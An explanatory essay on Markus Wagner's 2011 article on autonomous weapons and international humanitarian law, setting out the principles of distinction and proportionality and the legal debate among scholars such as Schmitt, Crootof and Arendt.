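# Markus Wagner's "Taking Humans Out of the Loop": autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law

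## The article, its setting and the kinds of weapon it separates

"Taking Humans Out of the Loop: Implications for International Humanitarian Law" is a short article on autonomous weapons by the legal scholar Markus Wagner, published in 2011 in the University of Tasmania's *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its rules developed around human beings who decide on attacks. Wagner asks what happens to those rules when the weapon is an autonomous weapon system (AWS), which, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human input.

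Wagner's 2011 text is hard to obtain, so the account of his reasoning below follows his later texts on the same question: the book chapter *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012), the notes to *Beyond the Drone Debate* (2012), a paper for the American Society of International Law, and a 2014 law review article. In the chapter, Wagner concludes that the law allows autonomous weapons only in circumstances so rare that the weapons would be useless for most operations.

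That conclusion rests on two principles of IHL. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An attack on an arms depot can satisfy distinction and still violate proportionality if enough civilians live nearby. The main treaty text for both principles is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the 1949 Geneva Conventions that sets out the main rules on attacks in international armed conflict. Wagner also regards both principles as customary law, which means that they bind states outside the treaty too. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

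Wagner calls this law's approach functional because it does not focus on robots or any other single weapon or technology. He accepts that states may not need a new legal framework if the approach can cope with autonomous weapons. But somebody would have to turn the two principles into software, and most of his doubts about autonomous weapons stem from his observation that computers have traditionally handled quantitative assessments better than qualitative ones. Matching a vehicle's outline against stored dimensions is a quantitative task, whereas judging what a frightened man running towards a patrol intends is qualitative.

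### The special edition and the debate around it

Wagner was teaching at the University of Miami when the article came out. According to the University of Wollongong's page *Markus Wagner*, he studied law at Giessen and Stanford, clerked for Aharon Barak when Barak was president of the Supreme Court of Israel, and worked in the Brussels office of the law firm WilmerHale before Miami appointed him in 2009. He moved to Warwick in 2016 and to Wollongong, in Australia, in 2018, and became a full professor there in 2024. His recent research is mostly on international economic law.

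The article begins on page 155 of volume 21(2), dated 2011/2012, a special edition on the law of unmanned vehicles. The journal built the edition around a 73-page survey it had already published, *The Laws of Man over Vehicles Unmanned* by Gogarty and Hagger (2008), which covered vehicles at sea, on land and in the air. *Unmanned vehicles* (Gogarty and Robinson, 2011) updates the technical part of the survey for the new edition and omits the legal analysis, with a notice that the other contributors' comments refer to the original survey.

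Several of the contributions concern weapons. Hagger and McCormack (2011), in *Regulating the use of unmanned combat vehicles*, come closest to Wagner's subject, asking whether the general principles of IHL are sufficient for such vehicles. McLaughlin (2011), in *Unmanned Naval Vehicles at Sea*, asks a similar question about the law on surface and underwater craft. Philip Alston, the former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, also contributed; his final report to the General Assembly, in 2010, had dealt partly with lethal robotic technology. The rest of the edition covers much more than war. Davis (2011), in *The (common) law of man over (civilian) vehicles unmanned*, deals with civilian uses, and Gogarty, in *Unmanned Vehicles, Surveillance Saturation and Prisons of the Mind*, argues that drones built to watch war zones could chill political life at home.

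Even that last piece uses a drone strike as its leading example. Gogarty recounts the death of Tariq Aziz, a young Pakistani who had volunteered at a meeting in Islamabad in late 2011 to document civilian deaths from drones. About 72 hours later, two missiles allegedly fired from a drone killed him and his twelve-year-old cousin in their car. Hagger and McCormack discuss the same case, and Gogarty quotes their statement that the accuracy of the reports is almost impossible to determine.

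When Wagner wrote, legal debate centred on drones. By his figures, the number of unmanned aircraft in the American military had risen from 167 in 2002 to more than 7,000 a decade later, and yearly spending on them had grown from $667 million to $3.9 billion between the fiscal years 2001 and 2012. Drones had been used almost only for surveillance over Kosovo, but they were now carrying out attacks in Afghanistan and elsewhere. Lawyers argued over targeted killing, including whether a state may hunt down a named suspect and whether such a strike is a lawful act of war or an execution without trial. In these strikes, a person far away still decided to fire. The title of Wagner's 2012 paper includes the phrase "beyond the drone debate" because he wanted to move the discussion on to weapons that could fire without a human decision.

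A few writers, most of them from outside the law, had already written on the subject. The roboticist Ronald Arkin published *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* in 2009, and Wagner cites him among those who expect unmanned systems to make targeting more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. The philosopher Robert Sparrow published "Killer Robots" in 2007. In 2009 he thought it unlikely that machines would be able to judge reliably how much force is proportionate to a threat in the foreseeable future. Wagner cites Peter Asaro's "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" (2008) for the worry that an army will launch more attacks if it risks fewer of its own soldiers. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, wrote about proportionality in air strikes in 2009.

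There was little legal writing on the subject. In a footnote on the legality of autonomous weapons, Michael Schmitt (2013) listed three works: Wagner's article and two others, both from the last months of 2012. That list may not be complete, but *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, also describes the debate as confined to a small community of specialists. It quotes Alston's complaint that the concerns were "almost entirely unexamined by human rights or humanitarian actors". The International Committee of the Red Cross did discuss autonomous weapons in its main report to the 2011 international Red Cross conference, and Wagner cites this as a sign that nobody should dismiss the issue.

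Military planners gave mixed signals about autonomy. In a 2009 roadmap quoted by Wagner, the Pentagon wanted unmanned systems to progress towards "a high level of autonomous tactical behavior". In a later edition, quoted by Human Rights Watch, it promised that humans would keep control over the use of lethal force for the foreseeable future. Britain's defence ministry said in 2011 that it had no intention of developing systems that work without human intervention in the chain of command. Human Rights Watch welcomed such statements but pointed out that a policy can change.

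### Remotely operated, automated, autonomous

Wagner sorts unmanned weapons into three categories to move from the drone debate to his own question. The 2011 article probably already used these categories, because the notes to his paper for the American Society of International Law cite page 157 of the article immediately before a remark on "this taxonomy". The Red Cross report of 2011 draws a similar distinction.

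A remotely operated system is an unmanned weapon, and a human decides on its attacks from a distance. Nikola Tesla patented a remotely operated boat in the 1890s that could have carried explosives, and in the Second World War the German army used a cable-steered vehicle called Goliath. Wagner's modern examples are the Predator and the Reaper, armed aircraft whose crews may sit thousands of miles away and communicate with them by satellite. He reports objections to these machines, including information overload and the emotional distance between operator and target. One operator may also command several vehicles at once. Because a person still decides whether and how to attack, the line of responsibility stays clear.

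An automated system needs no operator while it is working, because people give it the necessary data beforehand and it reacts to fixed cues. Wagner's early examples are the V-1 and V-2 rockets that Germany fired at Britain. His modern examples include automated sentry guns and sensor-fused munitions, which use sensors to find a target of the expected kind and detonate. He also includes the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft that can stay up for more than 30 hours. The legal difficulty lies in the cues, because a sentry gun that fires at anything warm and moving will fire at a shepherd as readily as at a soldier. The choice of cue therefore already raises the principle of distinction.

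Wagner describes an autonomous weapon system as one that does not depend on human input during its deployment or immediately before it, and that can identify and engage targets without being programmed to attack a specific object. People still fuel and arm it, but software selects which targets to attack, and when and how, and has to deal with many situations, including changing ones. The software would also have to follow a force's rules of engagement, which can change during a war, as they did in Afghanistan after strikes on civilian sites. Wagner wrote that, as of 2012, no military had used such a weapon in combat.

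Wagner is not entirely consistent about whether automated weapons have a human operator. He first says that they have one in the loop, as remotely operated weapons do, and a page or two later that they involve no operator during deployment. Both statements can be true if the human decision can come before deployment. Whoever sets a sentry gun has already decided what it will shoot at and roughly where, so the gun applies a human decision even though nobody is at the trigger when it fires. Only the third category, autonomous weapons, takes that decision away from the operator. The people who deploy an autonomous weapon have not settled the target, and its programmers had to write general rules without seeing the situation in which it will apply them.

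That reading makes the distinction one of degree, since a munition that searches a wide area for tanks has no specific tank in its program either. Sharkey offers a firmer test, which Human Rights Watch adopts. Both kinds of robot follow a program, but an automatic one runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, while an autonomous one works in an open, unstructured environment and adjusts to sensor data. On this test the classification depends largely on the surroundings, so a gun that counts as automatic in a sealed border strip might not in a town.

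Wagner cautions that an unmanned system may operate in more than one of the three modes, or even in all of them. In the notes to the other 2012 paper, Wagner says that autonomous weapons can also run by remote control or automatically, depending on the circumstances. The categories therefore describe ways of using a machine, and it may be impossible to tell from the hardware which one applies.

### In, on and out of the loop

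The phrase "out of the loop" in the article's title comes from a different set of terms, common in military writing by then, that classifies weapons by what a human can do at the moment of attack. Human Rights Watch set out these terms in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon with humans out of the loop selects targets and uses force without any human input or interaction.

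Wagner's scheme and the loop terms agree at the two extremes. A Predator is remotely operated and has a human in the loop, while a fully autonomous weapon of the kind Wagner has in mind has no human in the loop. The schemes differ in the middle, where Wagner has no category for a weapon whose human supervisor holds a veto, and the loop terms have none for a weapon that obeys fixed cues. An unattended sentry gun counts as automated in Wagner's scheme and as out of the loop in the other, even though it may only respond to heat and motion.

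Human Rights Watch doubts that a human veto is always effective, because the operator may have too little time to use it. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" therefore also covers on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. The operator of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to overrule it, according to the writer Peter Singer, and few operators are willing to do so. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Yet Human Rights Watch classes the C-RAM as automatic rather than fully autonomous, because it responds to a narrow kind of threat in a pre-programmed way. The loop terms alone were not enough for its purposes either, and it also had to use the distinction between automated and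 autonomous weapons that Wagner draws.

South Korea's SGR-1 shows how the two vocabularies correspond. It is a stationary sentry robot, armed with a machine gun and a grenade launcher, that the country installed for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. Its sensors can detect a person two miles away by day. As Human Rights Watch describes it, the robot watches by itself but cannot fire until a soldier gives the command, which puts a human in the loop and makes it, for the purpose of attack, remotely operated. An engineering journal reported that it also has an automatic mode in which it can decide whether to fire. If so, changing a setting moves the same weapon from one category to another. A state reviewing such a weapon under Article 36 would have to examine every mode it can run in, including any the army says it does not plan to use.

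## Distinction: telling military targets from civilians

### The treaty rules

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the principle of distinction. It obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, "at all times", and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The St Petersburg Declaration had already stated in 1868 that the only legitimate aim of war was to weaken the enemy's military forces. In 1996 the International Court of Justice counted the principle of distinction among the "intransgressible" rules of customary law.

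Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. As Wagner explains these terms, nature covers things that are military in themselves, such as weapons, depots and command posts. Location covers ground that matters to an operation, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing. Purpose means an intended future military use, and use means a present one. A school can therefore be a military objective while a unit fires from its roof and lose that status once the unit has gone.

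A person who is not a combatant is a civilian. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a farmer who shoots at a patrol is a lawful target while he is shooting. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes.

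Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not aimed at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

### From matching shapes to judging people

In his 2012 chapter Wagner tests autonomous weapons against these rules. His argument has four premises:

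1. Software can compare a target's shape and dimensions with stored values, so it can identify some military objects.
2. To classify a person, or an object with both civilian and military uses, an attacker has to judge the context.
3. Machines cannot make that judgement.
4. A lawful weapon must call off its attack when there is doubt.

Wagner concludes that measured data alone will not satisfy the principle of distinction. His premise about what machines cannot do explicitly concerns the technology of 2012, and he hedges it with phrases such as "at this stage".

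Wagner conceded that some weapons could already attack once enough features of a target matched a stored profile, and he expected them to become accurate enough for certain types of target in the near future. But a profile helps little with a bridge that carries commuters in the morning and ammunition trucks at night, because its shape stays the same. Broadcasting stations and power networks pose the same problem.

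The problem is worse with people. From a low-flying aircraft, a child whom fighters have forced to carry weapons may look like a combatant, and a man with a rifle may be hunting or protecting himself. The engineer John Canning proposed that robots attack only weapons, never people. Wagner doubts this would solve the problem, because civilians such as hunters may carry weapons too.

Because of the duty to abort, a machine that cannot judge context but can detect when its classifications are uncertain would keep calling off attacks wherever civilians were present, making it lawful but of little military use. The danger comes from a machine that misclassifies the hunter with high confidence, because nothing would trigger an abort.

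### The soldiers, the ball and the kirpan

Wagner modelled his main example on one in Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello's chapter "Robotic Warfare" (2012). Soldiers fighting an insurgency receive a tip that insurgents are hiding in a house. The tip is wrong. The villagers belong to a group that carries the kirpan, a Sikh religious dagger between a few inches and three feet long. As the soldiers reach the gate, boys wearing kirpans chase a ball towards it. Their father shouts at them to stay away, in a language the soldiers do not understand, and runs to the gate to protect them.

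Wagner sets two readings of the scene side by side. In one, children are chasing a ball. In the other, two armed targets are closing fast and a third, visibly agitated, is coming up behind them. To reach the right reading, a machine in the soldiers' place would have to draw several inferences:

- **The runners are children.** Height and build are measurable, so this is the easiest step.
- **The blades are not there for fighting.** A sensor can detect a blade, but its shape does not reveal why someone is wearing it. The machine would need to know about the religion and connect it with this village.
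- **The boys are running after the ball.** Their path leads to the soldiers as well as to the ball, so the machine has to notice the ball and work out that it explains the running.
- **The shout is a warning to the boys.** Translation software could give a machine an advantage over Wagner's soldiers here, provided that it could hear the words.
- **The father is afraid for his children.** Fear and aggression can both make a man run and shout. The machine has to attribute a state of mind to him, and the evidence for it lies mostly in the earlier inferences.

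These steps depend on one another. If the machine fails to recognize the ball, the boys seem to be charging and the father seems to be joining them. The false tip makes this error more likely, because a system that had taken it as data would start by assigning a higher probability that anyone near the house was hostile. The example therefore supports the premise that classifying people takes context more than it supports the premise that machines cannot handle context, which Wagner bases on the state of robotics when he wrote.

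### Whether soldiers do better

Wagner expects a human to read the scene correctly, though he admits that people could also misjudge the man with the rifle. Arkin, the roboticist whose 2009 book Wagner cites, gives such mistakes much more weight. A soldier who sees figures running at him fears for his life, may be angry about friends he has lost, and has perhaps a second to decide. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can hold its fire for longer because it has no life to protect. Arkin argues only that robots could come to obey the law better than soldiers do, not that they would be faultless.

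Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes two incidents that fit this case. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two American Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack the ship, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The official inquiry suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

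The *Vincennes* incident is good evidence that humans make errors under pressure, but it has little bearing on Wagner's distinction between quantitative and qualitative judgement. Judging whether an aircraft is climbing is quantitative, and Wagner already accepts that computers can make quantitative judgements, so the incident does not show that a computer could have understood the father at the gate.

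Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that robots would also lack compassion, which can stop a soldier from killing civilians. Schmitt replies that emotion has also led to atrocities, citing Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. Neither argument establishes whether emotion prevents more civilian deaths than it causes, and Arkin's comparison depends on the answer.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt's main objection would stand even if machines never learned to judge context. He was answering Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, and he accuses it of confusing two sets of rules. One set prohibits weapons that are unlawful per se, meaning in every use, such as biological weapons, which an army may not use even against enemy soldiers. The other governs how lawful weapons are used, and a soldier breaks it when he shoots a civilian with a rifle.

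Iraq could lawfully have fired its Scud missiles at troops in the open desert during the 1990–91 Gulf War, but firing them towards cities was unlawful because they were too inaccurate to hit the military objectives there reliably. Schmitt applies the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant at all. An army could lawfully use it against a tank formation in a remote desert, and a navy could use it from warships on the high seas far from the shipping lanes, because there would be no civilians to confuse with the targets. It would be unlawful to use the same weapon on a road that carried both military and civilian traffic.

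Schmitt himself sets limits on this argument. An anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful per se if it could not tell military targets from civilians, since its intended use would always put it among civilians. A weapon meant for empty areas has to be kept there by its range, its programming or a time limit, and someone has to establish that the area is empty. In the desert case, a human has already made the distinction before launch, and the weapon only has to find the tanks.

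Wagner can accept most of this, because he too leaves room for rare lawful uses. He and Schmitt differ more over doubt. Wagner writes that a weapon should abort in cases of uncertainty. For Schmitt, the presumption of civilian status applies only when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. That attacker may consider the value of the target, the safety of his own forces and the likelihood of another opportunity to attack.

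Schmitt thinks that software could in theory compute this kind of doubt. If the sensors detected a child, the probability that the target was a combatant would fall, and if they detected a weapon, it would rise. He calls these examples overly simple, and in Wagner's village they would conflict, because the boys are children and carry blades. Schmitt says it is harder to choose how much doubt should stop the machine from firing, because a reasonable attacker tolerates more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. He leaves that choice to human operators, who would have to program it for the circumstances in which they expected to use the weapon, so the machine would rely on their forecast of the context that Wagner considers essential.

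### Recognition and judgement since 2020

Eight years after Wagner's chapter, Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle, separated the abilities needed to distinguish targets from civilians in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020). He wrote that machines might already surpass humans at observation and recognition, citing detectors for concealed weapons and an AI system that reads breast-cancer scans. But machines remained far more limited than people in judgement based on awareness of the situation, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be unlawful. On Schmitt's reasoning, that conclusion is too broad, because an attack on tanks in an empty desert needs little judgement from the machine.

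Winter's division updates Wagner's argument without overturning it. Software can now match faces and hidden weapons as well as the outlines of vehicles, but the dispute over context remains. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges the stronger claim that machines will never be able to comply with IHL because they lack human understanding. Wagner does not need that claim, because his premise was about the machines of his day.

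In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), Winter writes that weapons which select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger are no longer hypothetical. His examples include the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and other airborne threats and automatically aims firearms at them. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian bomber bases. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, humans chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack by itself if it lost contact with its operator. Both systems target objects with recognisable outlines, so neither is evidence that a machine can classify the people in a village.

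Recent writers disagree about how well machines can tell combatants from civilians. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the task is often simpler than critics suppose. Where both armies wear uniform, a machine mostly has to recognise the uniform. Wood says machines can already do this, though the works he cites as evidence are from 2016 and 2020. He adds that a machine doesn't have to guess whether an enemy wants to surrender, because Article 41 protects a combatant who "clearly expresses" an intention to do so, for instance by dropping his weapon and raising his hands. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2026), by contrast, holds that the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments.

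Wood accepts that uniforms don't help identify insurgents who dress like civilians. He would program a weapon to treat everyone without a uniform as a civilian until they visibly took part in the fighting, for example by pointing a weapon at soldiers. The program would treat a lookout, or a man directing mortar fire by telephone, as a civilian, even though both may be lawful targets. Wood's rule avoids most of the inferences in the kirpan example, because the machine would not have to determine why the boys carry daggers or what the father feels. It would still have to determine whether a boy running at a soldier with a blade is attacking him.

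### How much error the law allows

A machine that classifies people will sometimes be wrong, and Article 48 sets no acceptable error rate. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that the article cannot require perfection. It points out that soldiers cannot always identify a figure in smoke or shadow either, and that a commander may take some risk of a mistake. The essay bases its case for banning autonomous weapons on a separate principle, that machines should not decide to kill people.

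Wood goes further, arguing that distinction applies to attacks and not to weapons. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among its staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. In Wood's view, the commander who sends the drone has directed the attack at the command centre, just as if he had dropped the bomb. Since the drone should kill fewer civilians, he may even have a duty to use it.

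The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a target, while the drone selects her as a target. Wood answers that a drone cannot attack anybody in the legal sense. In his view, it carries out a process, and the only attack is the one the commander launched. He acknowledges that this claim is controversial. It also depends on treating the whole mission as a single attack. If each shot were a separate attack, the drone's shot at the cleaner would be an attack aimed at a civilian.

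Even on Wood's terms, the command centre differs from Wagner's village. The commander knows before launch that the building is a military objective, so the drone's mistakes happen inside a lawful target. In the village, there are no insurgents in the house, and the only possible targets are the people at the gate. A soldier or a machine has to classify those people correctly to know whether there is anything there it may lawfully attack.

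## Proportionality: weighing civilian harm against military advantage

An attacker who has found a lawful target must still consider the civilians near it. Additional Protocol I does not use the word "proportionality", but Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol treats such an attack as indiscriminate even if every bomb hits the military objective.

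Article 57(2) sets out precautions for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm. If it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, or that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The duty to choose the less harmful means supports Wood's preference for the drone over the bomb in his command-centre example.

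Under both articles, proportionality depends on what the attacker expects rather than the outcome. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen. He has not broken the rule if five deaths were not excessive for the advantage he anticipated. By the same logic, a commander who expects dozens of deaths for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the building he attacks turns out to be empty. Somebody therefore has to form an expectation before the attack, which is difficult when a weapon picks its targets after people have released it.

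There is no agreed measure of "excessive". Schmitt and Thurnher say that it does not depend on comparing civilian casualties with the number of enemy fighters put out of action. Their only quantitative guidance is that a greater anticipated advantage justifies more expected harm. Some writers would condemn only attacks that are clearly disproportionate, but Wagner finds no basis for "clearly" in the treaty. He quotes an admission from a 2000 report on NATO's bombing campaign, written for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal: one cannot "easily assess the value of innocent human lives" against the capture of a military objective.

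### Why Wagner thinks nobody can program the weighing

In his 2012 chapter, Wagner suggests that proportionality may be even harder for a machine than distinction. He starts with the problem that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so nobody can say how many civilian lives a tank is worth. He cites the lawyer William Fenrick, who wrote in 1982 that such dissimilar quantities do not allow any reasonably exact equation.

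The weights also change with the circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher, who disagree with Wagner about much else, point out that destroying a command centre early in a war brings a greater advantage than destroying the same one when the enemy is close to defeat. The weights depend too on who does the weighing. Wagner expects military commanders to differ among themselves, and even more from a human rights lawyer. The jurist Antonio Cassese argued in 1979 for an objective standard. Wagner thinks one might have been desirable, but he finds nothing in the wording of Article 51 to support it, so he regards the balancing as inherently subjective.

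A pilot or drone operator makes this subjective judgement while looking at a particular situation. Wagner argues that with an autonomous weapon, the decision moves to the programming stage, where people have to make it "in an anticipatory fashion". They would have to write rules for choosing a target and a weapon, which means predicting the effect of each available weapon and checking whether another would achieve the same goal with less suffering. The software would then have to put a value on the military advantage, determine what civilian loss was acceptable and relate the two. If important information was missing, it would have to abort or prompt a human for input.

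Wagner finally argues that there is no single set of proportionality judgements to program. States had argued about the terms for decades without agreeing on them, so even a perfect programmer would have to choose whose judgement to copy. Wagner calls it "curious at best and potentially naïve" to expect quantitative analysis to produce the right results.

### The general's strike

Wagner argues that it is far from clear whose analysis of proportionality should go into an autonomous weapon's code, given how a senior general reasoned in a story from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. The general spent two hours watching video of a compound on another continent. Insurgents were going in and out, openly carrying weapons, and there were civilians inside. He ordered the compound's destruction because he thought the civilians should have known from the insurgents' presence that it had become a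 legitimate target. Wagner calls this use of the law debatable at the very least.

Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, adds that the video came from a Predator, that two insurgent leaders had slipped into the compound, and that the general proudly recalled choosing the size of the bomb. Singer's complaint, though, is about senior officers who use new technology to take over decisions that junior officers normally make. He also warns that live video gives commanders too much confidence. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans because the plan had put Americans there. A human who judges an attack from a screen may lack much of the context that Wagner wants a human to supply.

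The story is also weaker evidence for Wagner's last step than he suggests. Civilians do not lose their protection by staying in a building that fighters use. If the general did not count them because they should have known better, he made a legal mistake that a programmer could avoid. Wagner needs a case in which two commanders apply the rule correctly and still disagree.

The numbers in this example are invented and come from neither Wagner nor his critics. Two commanders are considering an attack on the same ammunition depot, and both accept a forecast of four civilian deaths. Each commander assigns points to the depot and to each expected death, and treats the harm as excessive if the deaths total more points than the depot.

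| | Value of depot | Weight per death | Total harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander A | 10 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Attack |
| Commander B | 6 | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Do not attack |

The commanders agree on the facts, and their arithmetic is correct. B might think the enemy already has more ammunition than it can use. The commanders must also decide what "excessive" means, since it need not mean "greater than". If B thought that harm became excessive only at two and a half times the advantage, her limit on acceptable harm would rise from 6 points to 15, and she would attack too.

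A programmer would have to set all of these values before the mission. He would also have to decide how to count injuries and ruined homes, and whether four certain deaths should count the same as a one-in-ten chance of forty. Somebody would have to decide when a depot's value should change as the war goes on, and how the weapon would receive the new value.

In this calculation, A's values imply a limit of five deaths for the depot, and B's original values imply a limit of two. The programmer could enter such a limit directly, without expressing lives and ammunition in a common unit, so the lack of a common unit matters less than Wagner implies. The programmer would still have to justify the limit, and a reasonable limit may stop being reasonable within days.

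### The conclusion of 2012

Wagner concludes that armed forces may use fully autonomous weapons only if they are certain at the start of the mission that the target is remote and the potential for civilian involvement is minimal. He calls the weapons useless because he thinks this condition excludes the very large majority of situations. As with distinction, he is judging the technology of the time, but here he suspects that the weapons may have trouble with qualitative judgements beyond the foreseeable future.

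This leaves autonomous weapons some lawful targets, so it is not a finding that they are unlawful per se. The claim that they would be useless is a military prediction, which Wagner supports only with the general observation that civilians and fighters are increasingly mixed together in modern wars. The prediction may be right for an army fighting insurgents in towns, but it is less convincing for a navy like the one in Schmitt's high-seas example.

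### Who has to make the assessment?

Wagner's argument assumes that if no operator weighs the attack, the software must. Four posts on an international law blog in the spring of 2015 tested that assumption. Sebastian Wuschka, a lawyer in Hamburg, opened the exchange with Völkerrechtsblog's *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015), which takes a position close to Wagner's. Wuschka would hold an autonomous weapon at least to the standard of a reasonable military commander. That standard leaves a margin of appreciation, a range within which commanders may decide differently without breaking the law. He doubts that a machine could take a decision within that range, and he considers three ways in which programmers might try to make it do so:

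- **Program every situation in advance.** Wuschka considers this unfeasible, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen on a battlefield.
- **Preset a tolerable number of casualties for each kind of target.** He says this contradicts the reason for having the test, since a senior enemy leader may be worth more than another soldier and the state of the whole conflict affects the value of both.
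- **Let the machine choose at random among the permitted options.** Human commanders also reach different answers, so supporters of this idea see no harm in it. Wuschka answers that people fill the margin with their conscience. He also thinks random choice is incompatible with Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary killing.

Wagner also relies on the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience where treaties have no rule. He concludes that the law does not allow delegating proportionality assessments to autonomous systems.

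Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale, replied in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015). She agrees that machines could not then make the assessment but argues that they do not have to, because an autonomous weapon is still a weapon and the duty falls on the commander who authorises the attack. The test for judging the commander is whether a reasonable person with the information available at the time would have expected excessive harm. The commander needs good grounds to think that anything the weapon might do within its limits would be proportionate, but does not need a program for every possible situation.

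Crootof's main example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Although the person who launches it does not know which radars it will hit, the commander knows that it will attack only radars that match its programmed parameters, within a certain area and for a limited time, and can weigh the likely civilian harm on that basis. Crootof counted more than thirty states that already had or were developing weapons that could select and attack targets independently, though they used the great majority under human supervision and in limited settings. She accepts that, as a general rule, commanders should not authorise such weapons for long-range unsupervised missions, in unknown territory or wherever they might respond unpredictably.

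Rieke Arendt, a doctoral student at Potsdam, objected that Crootof's examples do not involve real autonomy. In her own Völkerrechtsblog post, *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), she calls a weapon automated if a given input always leads to the same output. The Harpy finds and attacks a radar that fits its parameters, so a human has in effect made the decision. A weapon is autonomous if the same input leaves it a choice, for instance between this radar and the next one. Arendt argues that such a weapon itself decides upon the attack within the meaning of Article 57, so the system must make the final assessment and the commander's cannot replace it.

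She does not conclude from this that autonomous weapons should be banned. She argues that, because nobody has found a way to quantify the final weighing, an autonomous weapon may not do any weighing and may attack only where harm to civilians is unlikely. Simulation software like the kind that already helps commanders could check that condition. Her conclusion is close to Wagner's, but she lets the machine check each attack, while he requires certainty about the surroundings before the mission starts.

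Crootof has the better reading of the treaty. Article 57 imposes its duties on those who plan or decide upon attacks, and states wrote it with human decision-makers in mind. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it will destroy things has decided upon an attack, even if the details are not yet settled. But as Arendt points out, the more choices the weapon has, the less the commander can know about the attacks he is supposed to weigh, and at some point his assessment is little more than a guess.

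The Harpy may be closer to that point than Crootof suggests. Felix Boor and Karsten Nowrot of the University of Hamburg, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Identifying even more common ground* (2015), point out that radar also has civilian uses and that a mobile military radar might be near a hospital or a school. A commander who relies on the weapon's parameters would need good intelligence about the whole search area. Boor and Nowrot are more positive about South Korea's sentry robot, provided a human supervises it. A supervised robot, unlike a landmine, can let a group of refugees pass. They largely side with Wuschka and insist that a human must decide to launch an attack, but they think he and Crootof both accept the supervised use of such weapons.

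### Limits that people set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher show in more detail how a commander could weigh civilian harm against military advantage before launch, assessing each separately. For civilian harm, American forces already use a procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology. It estimates casualties from the weapon's precision and blast effect, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside them. Because the procedure uses objective data and algorithms, Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an autonomous weapon could carry out something similar.

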